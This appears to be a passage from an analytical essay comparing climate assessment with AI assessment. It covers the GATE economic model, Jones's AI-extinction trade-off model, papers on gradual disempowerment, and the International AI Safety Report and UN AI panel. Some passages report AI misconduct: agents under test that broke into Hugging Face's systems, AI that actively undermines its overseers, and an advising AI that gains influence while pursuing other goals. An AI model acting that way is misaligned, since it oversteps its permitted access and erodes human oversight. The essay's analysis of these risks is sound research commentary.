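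The United States has stopped taking part in the IPCC. A presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), lists the IPCC among the bodies the country is to leave. The IPCC has no formal procedure for withdrawal, so in practice leaving means not attending meetings or contributing money. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the decision, American officials had already missed a plenary for the first time in March 2025, and NASA had ended its contract to run Working Group III's support unit. The United States had provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history.

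American researchers are still involved in the seventh assessment, which has 55 authors at US institutions. Other organisations nominated them, and universities and charities are helping to pay for their travel. But as things stand, the US government will have no say in the wording of the summaries, and so no ownership of them.

The October session resumed online in December. Governments agreed a budget for 2027 of about 10 million Swiss francs, after China had joined the majority, according to a French diplomatic source in La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas*. They put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. The IPCC announced that its work could continue. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, called that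 announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading" because the work would continue only under very difficult conditions.

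## What do integrated models of AI and the economy calculate?

AI researchers can copy the computer models of climate research without any government's approval. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, did so in March 2025 with a model called GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous). The paper *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an integrated assessment model. It follows computing power through the economy instead of carbon, but like DICE it represents one world economy that makes a single good, and a computer program searches for the path with the highest total welfare.

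### From money to automated work

The first of GATE's three modules turns money into computing power. Researchers measure computing power in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Better algorithms achieve more with each step, so GATE counts "effective" FLOP, adjusted for progress in software. One effective FLOP per year costs

1 / (H × S)

where H is the number of operations a year that a dollar of hardware can perform, and S is how many operations of 2025 each one is worth. H starts at 10^18 and S at 1. Research spending, R, raises both. For hardware the equation is

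yearly growth of H = θ × R^λ / H^φ

where θ sets the overall productivity of research. With λ at its default of 0.14, doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only about 10%. Dividing by H^φ makes further gains harder to find as chips improve. Software follows an equation of the same form, and both kinds of progress slow down as they near their theoretical limits.

Expanding the stock of computing hardware quickly also costs more. On the default settings, adding 10% to the world's stock within a year costs about a third more than the list price, and doubling the stock costs ten times the list price.

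The second module converts computing power into automated work. What an AI system can do depends on C, the effective FLOP in the largest training run so far, and on ι, the extra running time it can spend on a hard problem:

capability = C × ι^(1/m)

By default ι can reach 100,000 and m is 2, so a system that runs for longer can match one trained with 316 times as much computing power. The share of all work tasks that AI can do is then

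f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log₁₀ capability − 30.5) / 6

for capabilities between 10^30.5 and 10^36.5. Below that range f stays at 10%, the share that GATE counts as automated already, and above it AI can do everything. Within the range, each tenfold increase in capability automates another 15% of tasks.

The third module calculates output:

Y = A × N^0.65 × K^0.35

K is capital, A is a constant, and N combines the human and digital workers on every task. The number of digital workers on a task is the computing power assigned to it divided by the computing power needed to produce one worker's output. Tasks are complements in GATE, so a shortage of labour in one holds back the whole economy. Economists call this a Baumol effect, and the parameter ρ, set at −0.65, controls its strength. The program then divides output among consumption, chips, research on hardware and software, and other capital. The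 spending on chips and research feeds into the next round of the loop.

### One turn of the loop

The following example uses the default settings and starts some way into a run, when the largest training run has reached 10^29 effective FLOP. (GATE begins at 5 × 10^25.)

1. Spending on chips and research makes the largest training run ten times bigger, or 10^30.
2. With the boost from longer running times, capability rises from 10^31.5 to 10^32.5.
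3. The share of tasks that AI can do rises from 25% to 40%.
4. Tasks that AI could only just manage before become cheaper to run. For the hardest of them, one digital worker needed about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP a year and now needs a hundredth of that, so the same chips can run 100 times as many.
5. People move to the 60% of tasks that AI still cannot do. If digital workers are so plentiful that automated tasks never hold up production, output rises by 45% with no new capital.
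6. In an economy of $110 trillion, GATE's starting point, that would be about $49 trillion a year to consume or reinvest.

The 45% is an upper limit. Under GATE's alternative assumption that nobody ever changes jobs, the fifth step gives 25%. Both figures are large because of the production function. With unlimited digital workers and free movement between jobs, output is proportional to 1/(1 − f)^1.65, which grows faster and faster as f approaches 1.

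### Growth of 23% in 2027

GATE became known for a default run in which the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both contributed to GATE, call growth of that size in 2027 "extremely unlikely" and say the default results are far too aggressive to be plausible. Epoch AI's guide to the online version says that the results are conditional on the model's assumptions and are not the organisation's own forecasts. It recommends GATE for studying the general pattern of automation and calls its numbers much less reliable. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode on the model, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of growth on that scale at about one in a thousand. Benzell objects that output would have to rise by about a quarter on average across every sector, including mining by hand and low-skilled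 cleaning, within two years.

The path that leads to 23% in 2027 has already failed at its first step, the investment for 2025. In the default run, the best level of investment in AI for that year is $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output. The GATE paper puts actual spending by the major AI firms in 2024 at about $200 billion, and Potlogea and Ho note that even commitments of $500 billion, such as OpenAI's Stargate project, are tiny compared with the model's figure. World output normally grows by around 3% a year, the rate that Erdil and colleagues used to update their starting figure.

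Potlogea and Ho tried to slow the model down. They added three obstacles:

- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, and so do less of it.
- Investors think there is a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over never find other work.

With all three obstacles, growth still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and passed 30% around full automation. The first two obstacles cut the best initial investment only from 24% of world output to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho think this suggests the world may be investing too little, though they admit they cannot identify the main cause of the gap between the model and reality.

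It is at least as natural to read the gap as a sign that the model is probably missing something important, since its recommended investment is more than a hundred times what firms recently spent and plausible obstacles close less than half of the difference. Potlogea and Ho concede that investors may see faults in GATE that its developers cannot. They also worry that adding more obstacles would force the model to give a particular answer, which resembles Pindyck's complaint about climate models.

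### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so much lower

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, expects AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years. In the GATE model's default scenario, world output grows by that much in five weeks of 2027.

Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks that firms will profitably hand to AI within a decade, which he puts at about 5%, by the average saving on those tasks. The share is small because he bases it on studies of what the AI tools of the early 2020s could do and on estimates of how often using them would be profitable.

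The size of that share explains only part of the difference. Automating another 5% of tasks in GATE, from 10% to 15%, can raise output by up to 10%, several times Acemoglu's figure. He treats automation as a way to do the same work somewhat more cheaply. In GATE, an automated task can receive almost unlimited labour, which frees people for other tasks. The rest of the difference comes from the loop. Acemoglu estimates the share for one decade, while GATE's share rises as output pays for more computing power, until AI can do every task.

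The two estimates could therefore be wrong for different reasons. Acemoglu's will be too low if AI systems take on much more of the economy's work than the early tools could. GATE's will be too high if firms are slow to use what AI can do, because in the model AI performs a task as soon as it can do so profitably. Potlogea and Ho conclude that it is unreasonable either to rule out explosive growth or to be certain of it. That position is sensible, but the weakness of all the available models supports it more than GATE's results do.

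### What the reviewers said

Epoch AI published two reviews of the paper, which make opposing criticisms. In one, the economist Ben Golub called the model an impressive achievement and thought that its treatment of technical progress would become a benchmark. He particularly liked that it distinguishes better software, which improves every chip already in use, from better hardware, which helps only those who buy new chips. He knew of no earlier economic model that did this. His main criticism was that the model uses a single fixed number, ρ, to describe how tasks depend on one another. AI that now makes an experienced worker more valuable might later replace or supervise that worker, and a fixed ρ cannot represent the change. Benzell made a related objection on the podcast, that GATE assumes the same relationship between every pair of tasks. Its users therefore have to accept one number for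 trimming hedges and driving buses, and nobody knows how to measure it.

The other review came from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks that AI may advance much faster than economists expect. Writing for Epoch AI, he said that the model's assumptions about research effectively ignore the possibility that AI systems could be faster or better than people, which he considered a fatal flaw. The playground's 95th-percentile scenario, meant to be an extreme, was much slower than the course he considers most likely. He spent about three hours on the GATE paper and skimmed some of it, but the paper supports his point. The model leaves out any effect of AI on research outside computing, partly because including that effect would often make growth accelerate without limit, and the model could not be solved.

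Potlogea and Ho take some comfort from being criticised from both sides. This defence would be stronger if the errors were known to cancel out. A model that leaves out both robots and superhuman researchers could be wrong by a wide margin in either direction.

The program can also return a path that beats all similar paths but isn't the best one overall, because it starts from a guess and improves it step by step. Epoch AI warns users about such errors and suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether the results change sharply. The paper's appendix still contained a bracketed drafting note about explaining how the program avoids the problem.

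### A cost-benefit model without the cost

GATE has no damage function. The nearest thing to one is a limit on waste heat, which caps the world's usable computing power at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, based on 1% of the Earth's annual energy budget. In the model, this heat makes additional chips less useful but doesn't harm anyone.

The equation for f, the share of tasks automated, plays the same role as the damage function in integrated climate models. It joins the technical half of the model to the economic half by converting a physical quantity into an economic one, and it has the least evidence behind it. Erdil and colleagues take the computing power needed for full automation from an earlier study that reasoned from the human brain and from evolution. They let users choose any value from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP, a hundred-million-fold range. The appendix bases the 10% starting share on two estimates,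 though Benzell said he had no idea where the figure came from. One estimate works backwards from world spending on computing, and the other comes from work by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo on automation between 1987 and 2017. Both are rough, and the paper allows for a factor of two either way.

This equation converts computing power into a benefit, but no equation in the model converts it into a harm. Users can cap the size of training runs or tax chips to see how much automation slows down, but because the default model has no harm for such a limit to prevent, the limit can only reduce welfare. The optional setting for research covers only its unpriced benefits, so the model can show too little investment in research but never too much. Golub pointed out that AI research also has unpriced harms, including political instability and the loss of control over weapons, and that slowing it down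 might be good for society. He called the study of such distortions the "lowest-hanging fruit" for later work.

Structural risk would require more than a damage function, because GATE leaves out the institutions through which the harm would occur.

| Part of structural risk | What GATE has in its place |
|---|---|
| A state that depends on its citizens | A planner that always maximises household welfare |
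| Political influence | No firms, parties or lobbies; the user sets any policy |
| Culture | Preferences that never change |
| Concentrated ownership | One representative household that receives all consumption |
| Loss of control | Digital workers that do whatever the planner assigns |

The most important part of GATE is its planner, whose goal remains household consumption even after human labour has lost its economic value. Full automation is therefore the best possible outcome for the household. The hypothesis of gradual disempowerment contradicts this assumption. GATE also does not calculate wages, so it cannot show households losing their main source of income. Erdil and colleagues would like later versions to include competing firms and market prices, which would make falling wages and growing market power visible. Those versions would still need to model how governments respond.

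### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, includes a harm in the calculation. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), he asks how long society should use an AI that brings rapid growth but might kill everyone. The working paper became a journal article in 2024. The paper's simplest model is closer to cost-benefit climate analysis than GATE is, and it can be solved by hand.

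If people use the AI for t years, consumption per person grows at a rate g, from c₀ to c₀ × e^(gt). Each year also brings a probability δ of extinction, so humanity survives with probability e^(−δt). Society should choose the t that maximises

e^(−δt) × u(c₀ × e^(gt))

where u is the well-being that a person gets from consumption, and death counts as zero. The solution is to continue as long as

δ × v(c) < g

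Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and they consume about $40,000 a year, so v is roughly 6.

In his main example, Jones sets g at 10% and δ at 1%, so using the AI is worthwhile until v reaches 10% ÷ 1%, or 10. How soon that happens depends on η, which in the Ramsey rule measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, v rises with the logarithm of consumption. For v to go from 6 to 10, the logarithm has to increase by 4, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e^4, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10% a year. The chance of surviving 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%. The best policy in this example is therefore to accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction in return for a two-in-three chance of being 55 times richer.

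Small changes to the inputs overturn this result.

| η | Best length of use if δ is 1% | Growth in consumption | Chance of extinction | Best length of use if δ is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times | 33% | None |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 4% | None |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 2% | None |

At a yearly risk of 2%, the AI would be worth using only if v were below 5, and v is already 6. If η is 2, well-being has an upper limit however high consumption rises, so there is less to gain from taking the risk. With GATE's default η of 1.45, Jones's formula gives just under nine years of use, consumption 2.4 times as high and an 8% chance of extinction.

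The discount rate, which caused problems in DICE, has no effect here. Higher consumption and extinction both last forever in the model, so discounting reduces the gain from one and the loss from the other by the same proportion. The answer depends instead on η and δ. Economists have some evidence about η, but Jones has none for δ and describes his two values of it as "completely made up." He offers the model as a way to understand the trade-off, which is a more modest claim than the one usually made for the social cost of carbon, and the model supports it. In the model, for instance, two people who agree about the danger could still disagree about AI because one of them is poor. An extra dollar means more to the poor person, who therefore has more reason to accept the risk.

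If AI cured diseases and lengthened lives, the limit on well-being would not apply to that gain, which would be in the same units as the loss. Jones finds that large risks could then be justified even if η is high. The simple model's baseline, by contrast, overstates the benefit of AI. Consumption in the model never grows without AI, but economies were growing before AI existed.

Such results also depend on careful computing. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a forum post by Tom Houlden that extends Jones's analysis, included estimates of how long society should pause AI. According to a correction in August 2025, the program had stopped at a local optimum, an answer better than those near it but not necessarily the best overall. GATE's users face the same risk. In the corrected results, a pause is optimal in some cases.

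Jones has since moved from asking how much AI to use to asking how much to spend on making it safe, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025). American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. Jones explains that if this risk is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to prevent it could be justified. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% a year is worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

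Jones makes his 5% conditional on how much the spending would reduce risk, which is the weak point. Barrage and Nordhaus could take the cost of cutting emissions from detailed models of power stations and vehicles. Nobody has a comparable estimate of what it costs to reduce extinction risk from AI by one percentage point.

Jones's first model also has only two outcomes: people die, or they live and consume. If they live comfortably but have lost all influence over their governments and economies, the model counts this as a complete success.

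### Putting lost influence into a model

Several papers from 2026 try to explain how that third outcome could come about. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) mathematically models the core loop of gradual disempowerment for one person who takes advice from an AI system. Safety researchers have long considered "boxing" an AI, which means confining it so that it can affect the world only through a narrow channel, such as answering questions. Whether this works depends on how much the answers influence the person who reads them. Many analyses treat that influence as fixed, but in this model the person's reliance on the adviser changes over time, and the adviser's influence can grow with it. The claim that boxing works must then be proved under stated conditions rather than assumed. The model also tracks how the person's power erodes when the adviser is pursuing some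 other goal.

This is progress on one of the missing pieces, and the mathematics resembles economists' existing models of habits and of customers who find it costly to switch suppliers. But an electorate is much more complex than one person following bad advice, because people can compare the advice they receive and a parliament can ban an adviser.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that governments often neglect serious but inconspicuous problems because institutions come to see human judgement as a slow and expensive step, and rationally remove it. The paper rejects the usual explanation, that officials have too little attention to spare. In its account, removing human judgement eventually leads to an equilibrium in which people still vote and officials keep their formal authority, but automated processes make the real decisions.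 If this is right, better-informed officials would not help much. To test it, researchers would need to measure who makes decisions in practice, which is much harder than counting who has the right to make them.

Taxation offers a more measurable link. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI systems process. It starts from the rentier-state argument and urges governments to pass the tax while they still depend on their citizens. The paper overstates its evidence when it says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich, though their citizens lack a say in government. A token tax could pay for people's needs, but because the revenue would come from AI, it would not make the state depend on its citizens again.

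A model could represent this link with one more equation, in which the state's responsiveness falls as workers contribute a smaller share of its revenue. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the equation would need at least one other variable, because a government that automates may also get better at predicting and preventing protest, which would make it harder for citizens to resist. These terms would be quick to add to GATE, but choosing their coefficients would require evidence from countries that have automated much of their administration while their tax base moved from wages to AI, and no such country exists yet.

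## How do international AI assessments combine technical and social research?

An integrated model would need equations linking AI to political power that nobody can yet estimate. An assessment body can instead describe those links in words and report where evidence is lacking. Two international bodies now do this for AI. Governments started the International AI Safety Report at a summit in Britain in 2023, and the United Nations (UN) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

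### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 agreed to support a shared scientific report on AI safety. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, a full edition in January 2025 and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026. The team summarises the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI (systems, such as chatbots, that can do many kinds of task) and on how people can manage those risks, but makes no policy recommendations.

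Governments comment on the text but do not approve it. About 30 countries, together with the European Union, the OECD and the UN, nominated the members of an advisory panel that reviews drafts. Bengio and the writers then decide what to print. Roughly 100 experts contributed to each full edition, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, provides the secretariat. TIME reported in February 2026 that the United States had declined to back the new edition. Bengio could publish without American consent, whereas at the IPCC one large country's objection can delay agreement on a sentence for days.

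The writers may cite work that has not been peer reviewed, because much AI research first appears as preprints or company reports. The 2025 edition instead lists signs of a good source, such as a clear description of methods, a frank account of their limits and a fair answer to likely objections. This rule suits technical research better than social research, because another team can often repeat a benchmark test within days, while an early estimate of AI's effect on wages may take years of data to confirm.

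A yearly report proved too slow, so the team published two short updates in late 2025. The October update covered new capabilities and what they imply for risk, and the November update covered safeguards and risk management. Neither was mainly about AI's effects on society.

Bengio's team uses "systemic risks" for harms that come from the wide use of AI across society, the report's closest equivalent to structural risk. In the 2025 edition, six of the 13 sections on particular risks covered systemic risks: labour markets, the gap between countries in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition has eight sections on particular risks, and only those on labour markets and human autonomy cover systemic risks. The team had decided to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems.

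The section on autonomy is mostly about individuals, rather than whether citizens keep their influence over the state. It covers whether people who rely on AI lose skills or judgement, and whether they become dependent on AI companions. One study it draws on found that doctors who had got used to AI help during colonoscopies became worse at finding growths without it.

The 2025 edition came closer to that question in its section on loss of control. The section distinguished "active" loss of control, in which an AI system undermines the people overseeing it, from a "passive" kind, in which people hand over decisions because they trust the system, cannot keep up with it or fear falling behind competitors. Passive loss of control is close to gradual disempowerment, but most of the section was about the active kind. Engineers can test for active loss of control in a laboratory, while studying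 the passive kind would require observing how ministries and firms make decisions.

### A UN panel that governments cannot edit

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to its *FAQ*, the panel must produce an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and may write briefs on subjects of its choice. It assesses existing research and does not prescribe policy. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments at which the panel presents its findings.

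The resolution limits the panel to non-military uses of AI. The panel can therefore study how AI changes labour markets, but not how it changes nuclear deterrence, which was Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of structural risk.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel. The UN Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. An American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The members' terms run until February 2029 (Minkara, 2026).

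In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke describes the negotiations over the panel, in which he represented a bloc of 134 developing countries. The bloc wanted governments to have a loose supervisory link to the panel and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence and largely prevailed, so the panel's findings do not need the UN's approval.

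The negotiators of the UN panel could not agree on detailed rules, so they left them out. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the rules for handling conflicts of interest and approving reports. At the IPCC, all member governments decide these rules together. The rules matter because four members of the UN panel have their main jobs at American technology companies (Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce). Members must disclose their interests, but readers cannot learn from a disclosure how the panel handles a finding that would embarrass a member's employer.

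Governments also keep some influence through funding. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund paid for the panel's first report. The funders could not edit it, but each could stop paying, as the United States has done at the IPCC.

### Forty members, mostly computer scientists

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page has a short biography of each member. The table sorts them by main field.

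| Main field | Members |
|---|---|
| Computing, AI and data science | 32 |
| Physics | 2 |
| Medicine | 1 |
| Economics | 1 |
| Philosophy | 1 |
| Children's rights and digital media | 1 |
| AI governance | 1 |
| Journalism | 1 |

Some of these placements are debatable. Leslie Teo, the economist, now runs a project that builds language models. Several of the 32 also study society, including Aleksandra Korolova, who teaches public affairs as well as computer science, and Maximilian Nickel, who works on the democratic governance of AI at Meta. Even so, only five members work mainly outside computing, natural science and medicine, and none of the biographies describes a political scientist, a sociologist or a historian.

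The balance by region and sex is much better, with 19 women and 21 men from all five of the UN's regional groups. Governments negotiated hard over which countries would be represented but seem to have paid less attention to the mix of disciplines, although the panel's mandate calls for a multidisciplinary body. The IPCC's early assessments had the same weakness.

### Seven groups with open doors

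The panel does have working groups. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic record of a General Assembly session in June, includes Bengio's account of them. The members chose seven themes that they thought mattered most to governments, and each theme became a chapter of the report:

- the science of AI and where it may be heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
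- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability.

Members ranked the groups and picked the one where they felt most useful. To keep the groups from working in isolation, they agreed that everyone could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. An editorial team with at least one volunteer from each group met weekly, as did the whole panel. The IPCC has to plan coordination between its working groups years ahead because they have separate staff and hundreds of authors, whereas a panel of forty people can coordinate by joining one another's calls.

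The panel's themes also encourage technical and social researchers to cooperate. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, would have put AI capabilities and risks in one working group and impacts in another, much as the IPCC separates the physical climate from its effects. The panel's group on democracy, by contrast, has to understand both how developers train a persuasive model and how voters react to it.

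But if each of the five members from the social sciences, the humanities, governance and journalism joined only one of the seven groups, at least two groups had nobody from those fields. Open meetings would help only if those five had time to attend, and most members already had two or three meetings a week.

The panel wrote its first report in about three months, with one three-day meeting in Madrid and more than 60 online. Its executive summary describes over 60% of jobs in 2018 as new "compared to 1945", but in the economics chapter the figure refers to American employment in jobs that did not exist in 1940. Outside reviewers would probably have caught this discrepancy, but the panel had no time for a wide review. It now plans to consult more outside experts.

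### Where the findings meet

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The report best combines technical and social research in its accounts of experiments on individuals.

One experiment involved nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, and their practice scores rose by 48% compared with students who had no AI. Others used a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, and their scores rose by 127%. In a later test, the chatbot group did worse because the students had been getting answers without learning the method. The tutoring version reduced this harm. The experiment connects an engineering design choice to an outcome that education researchers can measure.

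Research on persuasion also combines technical and social evidence. Additional training made a language model up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions added another 27%. In one laboratory study, a model optimised for persuasion moved opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. Raters judged 15 to 40% of such models' claims to be probable misinformation, and false claims were as persuasive as true ones.

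Neither kind of experiment shows what happens to a school system or an election. The panel acknowledges that researchers have a poor understanding of how individual conversations with AI add up to effects on society, because existing studies measure effects at a single point in time. Most arguments about structural risk lack this step. A laboratory experiment exposes a voter to one persuasive model, but voters in an election hear from rival campaigns, friends and journalists, some of whom may also use AI.

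The panel describes AI's economic effects as a chain from technology to access, adoption, diffusion and economic outcomes. A hospital may have access to an excellent model, for example, but gain nothing from it because its records are on paper. Technical evidence covers the start of the chain and economic evidence covers the end, while the middle depends on skills, data and how organisations work. The panel presents the chain as a diagram and does not estimate how long any step takes.

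The UN panel also reports a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and skilled forecasters. The median economist expected American productivity to grow by about 1.2% a year up to 2030, or by 1.9 to 2.0% if AI advanced rapidly. The panel's main text describes these figures as AI's contribution to productivity, which is a different quantity. Most of the disagreement about economic effects remained when experts assumed the same AI progress, and it was mainly over how labour markets would absorb AI. Better knowledge of labour markets would therefore resolve more of the disagreement in these forecasts than better knowledge of future AI capabilities.

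The panel is less convincing when it compares countries. American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI have seen a relative fall in employment of roughly 15%, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel treats this difference as evidence that institutions shape the effects of the same technology. Institutions may well matter, but the American figure covers only young workers in exposed jobs, and the panel mentions no such restriction for the Danish result. Some of the gap could come from comparing different groups.

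### How far the panel follows structural risk

The preliminary report has no chapter on structural risk or gradual disempowerment, but parts of both appear throughout. The panel warns of a race to the bottom between companies and countries, a structural cause in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. It also warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable authoritarian rule and weaken democratic accountability.

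The panel covers part of the link between automated office work and weaker political representation. It notes that if AI shifts production from labour to capital in a few firms and countries, governments that rely on taxing labour could face budget problems. It includes the effect on income-tax systems among the mechanisms it wants researchers to study. The report's next item concerns political power, but attributes the danger to data collection, surveillance and companies' influence over their regulators. The panel does not connect the two items by asking whether a state that no longer depends on workers' taxes would be less responsive to them.

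A political scientist on the panel might have asked that question, since research on rentier states is well known in the discipline, but the question might not have survived into the text. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel, told the General Assembly that 40 scientists who must agree will "build toward the center", and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She described the report as the floor of the panel's concern, not the ceiling. The IPCC's low 2007 estimate of sea-level rise came from a similar process. The pressure to reach consensus remains even when governments do not approve the text.

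Unlike the IPCC, the panel also does not grade its main findings by confidence. Its report includes both a measured result about drug discovery and a warning about authoritarian rule, and readers have to work out from the references how much evidence supports each. The panel does list areas where it cannot draw firm conclusions, including productivity, labour markets, the effects of governance and the effects of AI on society as a whole. The largest gaps are therefore mostly in social research. The existing economic studies mainly cover rich countries, large firms and formal jobs.

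Some of these gaps would persist even if the panel had more social scientists. The panel argues that the economic and social effects of AI will remain hard to measure unless countries update their official statistics and AI developers provide more data. An economist who wants to know which tasks a firm does with a chatbot may need usage records that only the chatbot's developer holds.

The full report from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due in 2027. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the full report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York that May.

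### A brief on a current incident

The panel can also publish thematic briefs between its annual reports. It released the first on 21 September 2026, about an incident that summer in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel's summary, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), lists three conditions for losing control of an AI system, all of which were present in this case: a goal that its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that allows it.

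According to the panel, the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. A structural analysis would also address why a leading company overlooked them. The summary does not, though it suggests borrowing incident reporting and independent scrutiny from aviation and medicine, and says AI safety may be a matter of collective security.

On the day the panel released its brief, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The brief can hardly have caused the declaration, since Finland's president and Norway's prime minister had led that effort. But the panel did give ministers a common account of the incident while they were discussing it, which an IPCC report could not have done.

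Thematic briefs are faster to produce than annual reports but get less scientific scrutiny, and the panel published this one before editing was complete. Members also differ in emphasis. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* (2026) quotes Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive on the panel, as saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Her employer has an interest in that view, but Ressa, who does not work for such a company, also criticised talk of killer robots. Bengio wanted the debate to separate what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate.

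### Comparison with the IPCC

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the authors? | Governments and observer organisations nominate them, and an elected bureau chooses | The chair and his team choose the writers; governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who approves the text? | Governments approve the summaries line by line | The chair and writers | The panel's members, by broad consensus |
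| How often does it appear? | Every six to seven years, with special reports in between | Yearly, with short updates | Yearly from 2027, with thematic briefs |
| How does it divide the subject? | Three working groups: physical science, impacts, mitigation | Capabilities, risks, risk management | Seven themes, each with a working group |
| Does it use common scenarios? | Yes, shared by all three working groups | Only for AI progress, from the OECD | No |

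The OECD scenarios in the 2026 Safety Report cover AI progress up to 2030, from stalling to rapid acceleration. They describe what AI will be able to do but include no storylines about the societies that will use it. The UN panel instead compares published forecasts that start from different assumptions and range from less than 1% extra productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output with a collapse in wages. Readers cannot easily tell how much of that range comes from disagreement about AI and how much from disagreement about economics.

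### One assessment or two?

In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues argued that a single body could not do all the assessment work. The UN has the legitimacy to lead a broad assessment that includes jobs, rights and development, and can involve countries that build little AI. But a process open to every government could be slow and vulnerable to political pressure, a serious problem when assessing the dangers of the most advanced systems. They therefore wanted a smaller independent group to assess those dangers separately, building on Bengio's report.

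Governments have ended up with something close to this arrangement. Most of the systemic risks that Bengio's team dropped in 2026, including market concentration, privacy and the environment, appear in the UN report. This division makes sense for each subject separately, but it works poorly for structural risk, whose causal chains run from a new capability to an institution and so cross the boundary between the two bodies.

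Bengio's double role helps connect the two sides of that boundary. The UN panel cites the Safety Report repeatedly and borrows its "evidence dilemma", the problem that governments that wait for firm evidence may act too late. Because the panel relies partly on the Safety Report, agreement between the two assessments is weaker confirmation than it looks.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, a 2025 paper by Rishi Bommasani, distinguishes evidence synthesis, which collects and summarises studies, from consensus formation, which establishes what a scientific community agrees on. For instance, a synthesis could report that three studies find fewer jobs for young programmers and two find no change. Forming a consensus would mean asking labour economists what they conclude from all five studies, and how confidently. Bommasani found early efforts at synthesis for AI but nothing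 that formed consensus, and proposed that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS lead consensus formation.

The UN panel, which began work the following year, partly fills this gap because it has a mandate to record both agreement and disagreement. But its members can speak only for themselves, and whose consensus they might express depends on the question. NeurIPS would be a good place to find out what machine-learning researchers think about deceptive AI systems, but their consensus would carry no special authority on whether a fall in wage taxes weakens democracy.

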